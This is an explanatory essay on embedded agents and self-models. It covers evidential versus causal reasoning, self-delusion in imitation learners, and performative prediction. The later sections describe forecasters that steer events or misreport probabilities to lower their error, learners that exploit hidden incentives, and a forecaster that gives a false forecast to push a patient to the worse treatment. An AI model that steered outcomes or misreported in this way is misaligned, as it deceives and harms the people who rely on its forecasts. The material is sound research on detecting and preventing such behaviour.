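The first robot gives itself a 0.5 chance of cooperating. When it considers cooperating, it rules out the two universes in which it defects, and its probability that the other robot cooperates becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. When it considers defecting, that probability is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Neither robot's action affects the other's in any of these universes, so the connection comes entirely from the first robot's uncertainty about which universe it is in. An agent like AIXI, which learns about its environment only from percepts, would use 0.5 in both cases if it started with the same overall chance that the other robot would cooperate.

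An embedded agent that plans perfectly compares all its possible policies using the environment model and ignores the prediction of its own next action. This is close to Levi's view that such predictions play no part in deciding. Agents that plan only a few steps ahead use the self-model to predict how they will act after those steps. Levi could accept this, since his thesis concerns only the options someone is currently considering.

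The theory relies heavily on two conditions. The *grain of uncertainty* condition requires the agent to give every possible sequence of actions and percepts a probability above zero, which rules out 0/0. The agent can meet this condition by including a universe in which everything happens at random.

The *grain of truth* condition requires the agent's overall predictions to give some weight to the true universe. If they do, they will almost certainly converge on the true probabilities of both the agent's actions and its percepts. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, which chooses its actions based on these same beliefs. Adding the agent's policy to the list of possibilities changes its beliefs, which may lead it to a new policy that may not be on the list. With two agents that model each other, this could go on forever. AIXI fails the condition whenever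 it meets another AIXI, because it considers only environments that a program could generate.

Meulemans and colleagues build on earlier work on *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the same oracle. A reflective oracle avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable agents with access to such an oracle include the universe they are in among those they consider. They prove the same for approximate planners that use a new kind of oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the agents' own predictive model.

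This shows that an agent can consistently include itself in its beliefs, but it doesn't solve Emmy's practical problem. No computer can run these agents, and they must all share the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation, such as a neural network, would probably violate the grain of truth condition.

Meulemans and colleagues also study what happens when several embedded agents interact. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution in game theory, no player can do better by changing policy while the others keep theirs. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The players may also believe that their own choices are evidence about each other's. The researchers prove that if agents meet both conditions and play the same game repeatedly, seeing each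 other's moves and knowing their own rewards, they will very probably come as close as you like to such an equilibrium in finite time. If the agents also share the same beliefs, their play approaches an *embedded equilibrium*, in which a common rule determines what would happen if someone chose differently.

A subjective equilibrium can still be a bad one, because experience corrects only beliefs about what actually happens. When agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, *any* set of non-random policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might take the $5 every day because it is convinced that taking the $10 would be a disaster. Its prediction that it will take the $5 and receive $5 would be correct every time, and it would never find out that it was wrong about the $10. So an agent can predict its own actions and percepts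 perfectly without knowing what its other options would lead to.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two copies of the same program are in separate rooms. They choose at the same moment and can't communicate, and each cares only about its own score:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Under causal decision theory, you should defect. Your choice can't affect your twin's, so the chance that your twin cooperates, q, is the same whatever you do. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q for every value of q.

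Evidential decision theory uses the chance p that your twin chooses the same as you. Cooperating is then worth 3p, and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if 3p > 5 − 4p, or p > 5/7 (about 0.71). In the four-universe example p is 0.8, so cooperating scores 2.4 and defecting 1.8. A causal decision theorist with the same beliefs would use q = 0.5 for both options and get 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting.

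The main argument for defecting is that it gives you a higher payoff whatever your twin does. A friend who had already seen your twin's choice would advise you to defect either way. Cooperating to get your twin to cooperate looks like propping up the mercury in a barometer to prevent a storm.

Evidential decision theorists reply that the barometer is a poor comparison. Forcing the mercury up breaks its connection with air pressure, but reasoning as usual doesn't break your connection with a twin who reasons the same way. They add that two players who took the friend's advice would get 1 each, while two who ignored it would get 3 each. The causal theorist can accept this and still say that each player would have got more by defecting, given what the other did.

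Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory for embedded agents. In their view, treating an action as an intervention makes sense if the agent is outside the system it is modelling. But an embedded agent's deliberation is part of its universe, so treating its choice as an intervention discards information about similar agents. They also argue that this information is often available, because AI systems may share a base model, and because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

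This is a good argument about prediction, since a bystander who learned that you had cooperated should raise their estimate that your twin had too. The causal theorist disputes only whether you should base your choice on that prediction. Conditioning on one's own actions can introduce its own errors, so it isn't a safe default even for an embedded agent.

There is also a possible middle position. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether Emmy should act as if she controls both robots when an exact copy of her is running the same code. Perhaps she has "logical control" over both, and less control over agents that are only similar to her. Functional decision theory develops this idea by having the agent consider what would happen if the shared decision procedure gave a different answer. Nobody has worked out in general how to reason about a fixed program giving an answer that it doesn't give, which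 is the same difficulty as in the five-and-ten problem. This position also makes the dilemma partly a question of identity, because both moves are Emmy's doing if she identifies with the program, but only one is if she identifies with a single robot.

Suppose we define the marker of agency by *causal* influence. If causal decision theory is right, the marker requires the kind of knowledge that good choices depend on. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons as you do, this includes knowing that your move has no effect on your twin's. An agent that cooperates can still have the marker, because it may know this and cooperate anyway.

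If evidential decision theory is right, an agent can make choices without having the marker. The environment model of an embedded Bayesian agent doesn't by itself separate what an action causes from what it indicates, yet the agent can compare its options and act on the comparison. Broadening the marker to include any representation of how outcomes vary with one's actions would cover such agents, but the greenhouse forecaster might then qualify too. Its log entry of "10 degrees" is excellent evidence that the greenhouse will be cold, even though the entry has no effect on the temperature. Blurring the difference between the forecaster and the controller in this way is a good reason to keep the causal requirement and accept that some agents that choose on evidential grounds may not meet it.

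An agent's behaviour in the dilemma won't show which kind of influence the agent represents. In one example from Meulemans and colleagues, two embedded agents play the game repeatedly for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and care only about the current round. They are copies but don't know it. With these payoffs, each cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose each starts with a probability of 0.1 that the other is a copy, and thinks an unrelated player has a 50% chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. After three rounds in which both defect, the probability that the other is a copy is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125) ≈ 0.47. After four it is about 0.64, so both start cooperating and never stop.

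Agents that keep their beliefs about themselves separate from their beliefs about the environment can also learn to cooperate, but for a mistaken reason. They can come to believe that the environment copies their moves, so that cooperating *causes* the other player to cooperate. An experimenter could distinguish this belief from the belief that both players run the same program by asking an agent what would happen if someone overrode its choice and pressed its button. An agent that believed in copying would expect the other player's move to change too, while one that believed they only ran the same program, and understood that the press was forced, would not.

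## What goes wrong when a predictor treats its own actions as evidence?

An embedded Bayesian agent learns about its universe partly from its own actions. This is sound if its actions depend on the facts it is uncertain about, but it goes wrong when a system learns to predict someone better informed and then acts in that person's place. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this mistake *self-delusion*. They illustrate it with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer tells it the menu has tacos instead, and it agrees, but the next time the customer asks, it says cheeseburgers again. On their account, the chatbot has treated its own guess as evidence about the menu.

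### The prize and the frog

Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows which is which opens a box. A predictor learns from many rounds of this without access to the expert's knowledge. In the original example the expert is always right, but Ortega and colleagues note that the problem also arises with fallible experts, so suppose this one picks the prize box 90% of the time.

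If the predictor sees the expert pick box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | pick 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Now suppose the predictor has to pick a box itself, by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 0.5 and picks one at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it adds this pick to its history as though the expert had made it, it will again put the probability of a prize in box 1 at 0.9. It would have been just as confident about box 2 if it had picked that instead.

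A coin toss can't reveal where the prize is. The predictor picks box 1 with the same probability q wherever the prize is, so treating the pick as an intervention gives

P(prize in 1 | do(pick 1)) = (0.5 × q) / (0.5 × q + 0.5 × q) = 0.5.

The location of the prize is a hidden common cause of which box the expert opens and what is inside that box, much as air pressure influences both the barometer and the storm. The expert's pick is therefore evidence about the location, and so about what the expert will find. When the predictor picks, the location doesn't influence the choice, so the pick is not evidence about the location.

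To get the right answer, the predictor has to know both that the pick was its own and what the pick can change. Suppose a host waits for the pick and then puts the prize in the chosen box 90% of the time. After the predictor picks box 1, the probability that the prize is there is 0.9, even if the predictor chose by flipping a coin. The correct inference depends on whether the prize was placed before or after the pick.

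### Getting stuck on the wrong machine

In the box game, the mistake lasts only until the box opens, but it can last much longer when the feedback is less clear. Ortega and colleagues simulate a choice between five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and each of the other four pays out 25% of the time. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The predictor imitates this expert without knowing which machine is best.

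Suppose the predictor tries machine 3. The table gives the probability it should then assign to machine 3 being the best, and the probability it reaches if it treats its own choice as the expert's. Both are calculated from these numbers.

| | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After playing and losing | 0.33 | 0.08 |
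| After playing and winning | 0.82 | 0.43 |

A deluded predictor becomes *more* confident that a machine is the best one after losing on it, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one, and a loss is a third as likely on the best machine, so the choice and the loss together double the odds that the machine is the best. The predictor is then more likely to play the same machine again, and it counts that choice as further evidence.

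Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the predictor treated its choices as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won five of the twenty rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first and was mostly playing the best one by the end of every run.

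### When the error can't arise

If the predictor can see everything relevant that the expert knew, its own pick gives it no further evidence. For example, if the box with the prize is labeled "prize", conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The error also can't arise if nothing hidden influences both the expert's actions and what follows them, as when the expert in the box game picks at random. For an expert who is right with probability r, the deluded predictor's probability is too high by r − 0.5, which is zero if the expert picks at random and largest if the expert is always right.

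In other cases the error can arise but does little harm, because observations soon reveal the hidden fact. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) varies how random the expert and the environment are. When the environment is noisy and the expert is fairly consistent, an imitator that conditions on its own actions infers the hidden fact mostly from those actions, and fails. It matches the expert only if the expert's choices are noisier than the environment, so imitating a more reliable expert can make the problem worse.

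### Training that treats actions and observations differently

More recordings of the expert won't help, because 0.9 is the right answer about the expert's picks. Ortega and colleagues propose changing how the system trains. It makes two kinds of prediction, and each gets its own training signal:

- **Observations.** The system predicts what it will observe next, and training penalises it for having given a low probability to what actually happens. This is *factual teaching*.
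- **Actions.** The system predicts what the expert would do, samples an action from that prediction and carries on from there. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the system for having given that action a low probability. This is *counterfactual teaching*, because the expert's action never takes place. It doesn't enter the system's history either.

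In the box game, the system's own picks of box 1 now lead to the prize half the time, so the best prediction after such a pick is 0.5. The system only has to learn what usually follows its own picks, without calculating P(prize in 1 | do(pick 1)). Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible system trained to the optimum in this way makes the same predictions as one that treats its past actions as interventions.

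Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is available during training. If there are only recordings, and the system picks box 1 in a round where the expert picked box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Using the ending of a round in which the expert did pick box 1 brings the error back, because the prize was probably in box 1 in that round. Even a recording of every possible sequence would have this flaw. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

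A language model also has to distinguish its own words from the user's, because only the user's can be evidence about what the user knows. It therefore has to learn two versions of each word. With two possible words, there are 8 three-word histories, but 64 when each word is also labeled with its source.

### The padlock

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can lose the delusion without an expert if it trains on its own actions and their real results. The experiment uses a game in which a player opens a padlock by setting 15 on–off switches to match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the other five change. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on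 games played by experts who knew the whole code and so never flipped a switch unnecessarily.

The network could learn the ten fixed digits but had no information about the other five. A simpler version with three changing digits shows the resulting delusion clearly. Suppose all three switches start off and the network turns them on one after another. The network then predicts with near certainty that the lock will open, because an expert would flip all three only if all three were wrong. But the network flipped them without any information about the correct combination. If the lock didn't open at the start or after either of the first two flips, five of the eight combinations are still possible, so the chance that the current one is right is one in five.

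To measure delusion, the researchers compared the network's predicted chance of success with the correct one, using the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions match. After training on expert games, the score was 1.386. A network would get this score, for example, if it were certain of success when the real chance was one in four, since ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The researchers then let the network play, labelled the games in which it didn't open the lock as failures, and trained it on the results, which lowered the score to 0.177.

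The network's play improved much less than its predictions. It opened the lock in 16.3% of games before this extra training and 17.1% afterwards. A network trained for the same total number of steps, but only on random play, opened it in 0.05%. The network had therefore learned most of its skill at opening the lock from the expert games. Training on its own games mainly corrected its predictions of what would happen after its moves.

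This remedy works only if the network sees the real results of its actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text ends up in web pages it later trains on, the training will only confirm its delusions. In the padlock game, a wrong code leaves the lock shut however confident the network is. The researchers have to draw a new code independently of the network's moves and let the network see whether the lock opens, but they don't have to reveal the code.

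### Underrating one's own later moves

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which the hidden fact is who will make the later moves. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, so choosing them is the best plan. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose.

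Suppose a predictor learns from players who choose at random, and researchers then use it as a player by asking it which moves go with winning. Half the players start with a diamond, and a quarter of those win, so these wins make up 1/8 of all games. The other half start with a heart, and half of those win, making up 1/4 of all games. Only a third of winners therefore started with a diamond, so the predictor starts with a heart two times out of three. But after a diamond, it would choose diamonds every time, because every winner who started that way did. It usually avoids a winning opening because the players it learned from usually followed that opening with losing moves.

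Training the predictor on its own games corrects this too. It now always wins after a diamond, so 1/3 of its games are wins that open with a diamond, and 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 are wins that open with a heart. The next version therefore opens with a diamond half the time, and later versions do so with probability 2/3, then 4/5, and so on towards 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in any game of this general kind, as long as the first policy sometimes tries every action.

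Their experiment with noughts and crosses supports the prediction about play. A network trained on all 255,168 possible games scored 0.71 when moving first against a random opponent, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of training on its own games, it scored 0.83. Measured incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6, but the theorem only guarantees that incoherence disappears in the long run.

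### Evidence from language models

Douglas and colleagues suggest how self-delusion could affect a language model. A model asked who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell". When it predicts the next words, it treats that guess as text by someone who knew who wrote the paper, so it continues as if Maxwell were the right answer. Douglas and colleagues leave experiments on full-scale language models to future work. There seem to be no published tests of this exact error in language-model agents since 2025, though two studies from 2025 test similar behaviour.

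In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues gave models two possible latitudes for a city, then let them reconsider their answers. The researchers sometimes showed a model its first answer and sometimes replaced it with "xx". Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21, although the answer contained no new information.

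The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the first answer came from another model of similar size. This is evidence against self-delusion, which the effect resembles, because a model that mistook its own answers for someone else's evidence should have reacted similarly in both cases. Gemma responded to the difference between its own answer and another model's, but it gave extra weight to its own, even though the other model's answer was more likely to add information.

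In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), models kept a running total. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number in a list and add it. When the researchers put more wrong answers into the model's earlier turns, it made more new mistakes at turn 100. This happened even with very large models that answered without reasoning first. The model could see the whole list, so the task had no hidden facts to infer. A predictor could still take the errors as evidence that whoever was answering was bad at arithmetic, which would be closer to incoherence than to self-delusion.

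Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 trained to reason through reinforcement learning didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn from scratch because their earlier reasoning was no longer in their context. Only the first explanation would support Douglas and colleagues' remedy.

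*On-policy self-distillation*, a common training method reviewed in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), resembles counterfactual teaching, although its purpose is to improve reasoning. A language model writes a solution to a problem. A copy of the model that has seen the correct solution then gives its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the first model towards them. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that under one standard version of this training, the best the first model can do is match the copy's average prediction over everything the copy might have seen, which should make it suitably uncertain. However, *DAPD* (2026) attributes "confident predictions without the information that supports them" to the copy's extra information. Training a model on its own text may therefore not be enough to make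 its confidence match what it knows.

### A habit or a self-model?

The padlock network corrected its predictions by learning what follows moves made without the code. There was no sign that it had learned which player it was. In the box game, a predictor trained only on its own picks could answer 0.5 after every pick. That answer would be right for its own picks, but it would ignore the useful information in the expert's picks.

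A predictor that takes turns with the expert has to answer 0.9 after the expert's picks and 0.5 after its own, so it needs some sign of who picked. A label is enough, such as the markers that separate a user's words from a chatbot's. Brains may use something similar. Ortega and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command, so that the brain doesn't mistake its own movements for outside events. This might be why people can't tickle themselves.

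With labels, the predictor can simply learn to ignore picks with this label when working out where the prize is. This habit is weaker than an explicit self-model of influence, because the predictor doesn't have to represent itself as the one picking, or represent what its picks can change. If the host started moving the prize after each pick, a predictor with only the habit would keep answering 0.5 until further training corrected it. One that represented its picks as its own, and could work out what they affect, could switch to 0.9 as soon as someone told it what the host was doing.

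## What changes when a forecaster knows that its forecasts alter events?

The greenhouse forecaster can't affect the temperature because nobody reads its log. If the gardener started reading it, they might see a forecast of 10 degrees and turn on the heater, and the greenhouse would end up warmer than forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts.

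A forecast that alters events can defeat or fulfil itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, the hospital may arrange extra care that keeps the patient well. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient may die as a result. The prediction of death then looks accurate even if treatment would have saved the patient.

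### Accurate forecasts as fixed points

Perdomo and colleagues describe this influence with a *distribution map*, which gives, for each predictive model, the data that would result from putting that model to use. They note that putting a model to use can be read as an intervention. For a single forecast p of a yes-or-no event, the map is just a function:

f(p) = P(event | do(forecast = p)).

The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, which makes p a *fixed point* of the function.

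In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any forecast that carried authority. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that at least one accurate forecast always exists if the outcome f(p) is a continuous function of the published forecast p. The graph of f is then an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where f(p) = p.

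If people react abruptly to forecasts, there may be no accurate one. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid-19 wave is above one half. If distancing always prevents the wave and nothing else does, there will be no wave when the forecast is above one half, and there will be one otherwise. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making a *conditional* forecast, such as "a wave without distancing, and no wave with it", which is correct whatever the policymakers do.

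### Three forecasters

Suppose a newspaper publishes every week the probability p that a small bank will suffer a run, in which savers rush to withdraw their money. Readers take the forecast seriously, so a run happens with probability f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The forecast is accurate only if p = 0.1 + 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5.

The newspaper measures its forecaster by squared error, which is (1 − p)² if there is a run and p² if there isn't. The expected error is

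f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

The expected error is 0.25 for the accurate forecast and only 0.1 for a forecast of 0 or 1. Boeken and colleagues explain this by splitting the error into (p − f)², which measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and f(1 − f), which measures how unpredictable the event is.

| Forecast | Actual probability of a run | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected error |
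|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The newspaper might use one of three forecasters. The first ignores its influence and adopts the rate of runs that followed its last forecast. If it starts at 0.2, its next forecasts are 0.26 and about 0.31, and after ten updates it has reached 0.47, because each update shrinks the gap from 0.5 by a fifth. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining converges if the error measure is well behaved and the model's influence is weak enough. They call the end point *performatively stable*, because retraining there changes nothing.

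Another forecaster knows how readers react and wants to be accurate, so it works out the answer and reports 0.5 immediately.

The third forecaster has the same knowledge but minimises its expected error, so it reports 0 or 1. That forecast is *performatively optimal*, meaning that no other forecast has a lower error once each forecast's effects are included. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

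The third forecaster is in effect choosing between a world where runs are rare and one where they are common. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which improves predictions of the world as it is, from *steering*, which changes the world so that it is easier to predict. If the forecaster switched its forecast from 0.5 to 1 and the probability of a run stayed at 0.5, its expected error would double to 0.5. The error falls to 0.1 only because the forecast raises the probability of a run to 0.9, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

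Expected squared error is the same in the two worlds here, but a small change would make it differ. If a forecast of 1 raised the probability of a run to 0.95, that forecast would have an expected squared error of 0.05, and the forecaster would cause runs nearly every week to minimize its error.

Once the unaware forecaster has settled at 0.5, newspaper readers couldn't distinguish it from the accurate, informed one. Their forecasts would differ if readers began to react half as strongly, so that f(p) = 0.1 + 0.4p. The accurate forecast would then be about 0.17. An informed forecaster could switch to that as soon as it learned of the change, while the unaware one would publish 0.5 again, and the real probability that week would be 0.3.

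The two informed forecasters have the same self-model of influence and differ only in their objectives. A forecaster that knows its influence can deliberately steer events, but whether it does depends on its objective.

Wanting to be accurate doesn't always determine which forecast to make, because several forecasts can be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a different version of the bank example in which 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. The newspaper could truthfully announce either a 10% or a 90% chance of a run. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that in such cases even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

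### Does training reward steering?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that an AI predictor could be dangerous even if accuracy were its only goal, because it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable. Predictable worlds aren't generally good ones, and the paper notes that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People might also help fulfil a forecast they dislike. For example, if a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, each shareholder is better off selling, even if they would all prefer the price to stay up.

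One objection is that ordinary training doesn't reward this behaviour. A model that learns from historical records can't change them. Even if it learns from the results of its own forecasts, a standard training step treats those results as fixed. Suppose the newspaper's forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 and runs then happen 42% of the time. The training step moves the forecast up towards 0.42. To reduce its error by steering events, the forecaster would have to move the opposite way, since its expected error is 0.244 at 0.4 and 0.226 at 0.3. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeated training of this kind leads to a fixed point. If there are several, the one it reaches depends on where it starts, not on how well each one scores.

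Hubinger and colleagues accept that historical data give no incentive to account for one's influence. They add that such data give no incentive to ignore it either, because they contain no cases where the model's forecast should have affected events and didn't. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways in which steering could arise without training that directly rewards it:

- **Search.** A model might compare possible predictions by their expected scores and report the best one. Such a model could find 0 or 1 in the bank example without ever having practised steering.
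- **Selection.** Developers or markets might keep whichever forecasters have the lowest measured error. If several newspapers each used a different forecaster in a different town, one that always said 0.3 would beat one that always said 0.5, although only the second would be accurate.
- **Generalisation.** "Report the true probability" and "report whatever minimises error" recommend the same forecasts as long as nobody reads them. A model that learned only from such cases could have picked up either rule, and the difference would appear only after publication.

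Hudson also mentions that developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based training. The arguments from search and generalisation show how steering could happen, but not how likely it is. Language models learn to predict fixed text, so the question of steering arises for them only once their outputs affect what they predict. There is experimental evidence for selection.

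### Testing which learners exploit their influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study *auto-induced distributional shift*, where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own future inputs. They don't regard this as bad in itself, since a collision alarm that works well makes its own warnings come true less often. They ask when a learner will exploit such a shift to improve its score, although its designers didn't intend it to. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner would behave as though it weren't there, however long it trained.

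Two simple "unit tests" check whether a learner will accept a larger error now to reduce its error later. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so its best prediction for the current step is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error now and removes the other number's whole variance from the error at the next step. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this trade.

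The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and subtracts a full point from the next one. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −1/2. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a failure here because it shows that the learner is exploiting its influence on the future.

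Learners trained with standard methods passed both tests, but they often failed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that has invested tends to have a better score when learners are compared, so its copies spread. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons. The measure of success was the same with and without this step, so knowing what a system is scored on isn't enough to predict whether it will steer.

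Two further experiments help to explain the failures. When the researchers replaced the copying step with a reinforcement-learning method that maximised total reward over recent rounds, learners cooperated only if this period was longer than one round. That fits the idea that the outer process optimises over a longer period than the learner does. But population-based training caused failures even when it compared learners after every round, so there had to be another mechanism.

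Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with no population and no concern for future reward. A learner that usually repeats its previous move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although the present move can't change the previous one. This resembles the mistake in the prize-box game, where a predictor treats its own pick as evidence about something the pick didn't affect.

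These learners had no self-model of influence. The learner in the first test was just two adjustable numbers, and the policy in the main version of the dilemma was a single number. Steering doesn't require a self-model, since a selection process can find forecasts that steer events without anything representing why they work. A forecaster with a self-model could calculate which forecasts would steer events before making its first one.

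Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment. A learner that invests in one copy soon leaves it, so a competitor gets the benefit. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the normal level in both tests, although some small populations with very frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, where showing someone an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. The extra change appeared only among recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive. The researchers built these effects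 on users into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can amplify them, but not how large they are on real news sites.

### Scoring rules that remove the incentive

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster that can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule (one where only the honest report gets the best expected score) can fail when forecasts are performative, meaning that they affect the outcome. This can happen even if there is exactly one accurate forecast and the forecaster has only modest influence.

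Suppose a run happens with probability 0.64 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast. The accurate forecast is 0.8, with an expected squared error of 0.16. A forecast of 0.9 has a lower expected squared error, 0.154, although the real probability is then only 0.82. The forecaster exaggerates because a higher forecast makes the outcome slightly more certain. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated patterns of influence, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

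Different scoring rules can reduce the problem for yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a rule can make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired if the penalty for a given error grows exponentially with the probability of the event. Under one such rule, the forecaster in the original bank example would report 0.55 when the real probability was 0.54. But an error near 2/3 would be penalized about 600,000 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. A newspaper could hardly pay a human expert on those terms, and an AI might learn to forecast well only where the penalties were large. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee this kind of precision. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs another class of rules for yes-or-no forecasts that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

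Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the inaccuracy and leaving out the unpredictability. In the bank example, the penalty would then be 0 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.01 for a forecast of 0 or 1. The newspaper can't observe f directly, but it can publish the same forecast for n similar banks and record the proportion r that suffer runs. It then uses

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

as the penalty. The second term corrects for chance variation in r, so on average the result equals the true inaccuracy. This works with as few as two banks. It removes the reward for making events predictable, but where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate, the forecaster gets a perfect average score for any of them.

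Hudson's solution is to make forecasters compete. It uses conditional forecasts, which avoid the original problem but create a new one. Suppose a patient must choose between a treatment that works with probability 0.5 and one that works with probability 0.25. A forecaster that minimises squared error has an incentive to steer the patient to the worse treatment, because its result is easier to predict (the expected error is about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the better treatment). So the forecaster gives the better treatment only a 0.2 chance of working. The patient then chooses the other one, and the false forecast is never tested.

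Now suppose the patient consults two forecasters, pays each the other's error minus its own, and believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one forecaster lies and the other honestly says 0.5, the patient still picks the better treatment. The liar's expected error is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar loses 0.09. If both lie, each earns 0, but either could earn 0.09 by telling the truth.

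A forecaster no longer gains by steering the outcome, because making it more predictable helps both forecasters equally and the subtraction cancels the benefit. Hudson proves that this arrangement leads to the best action and honest forecasts about it. He also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can do so.

Hudson tested the idea by training small networks to predict the results of eight possible actions. He designed the training to account for how predictions affected the decision. Without competition, the networks' overall accuracy rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Both continued to improve with competition, which also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it.

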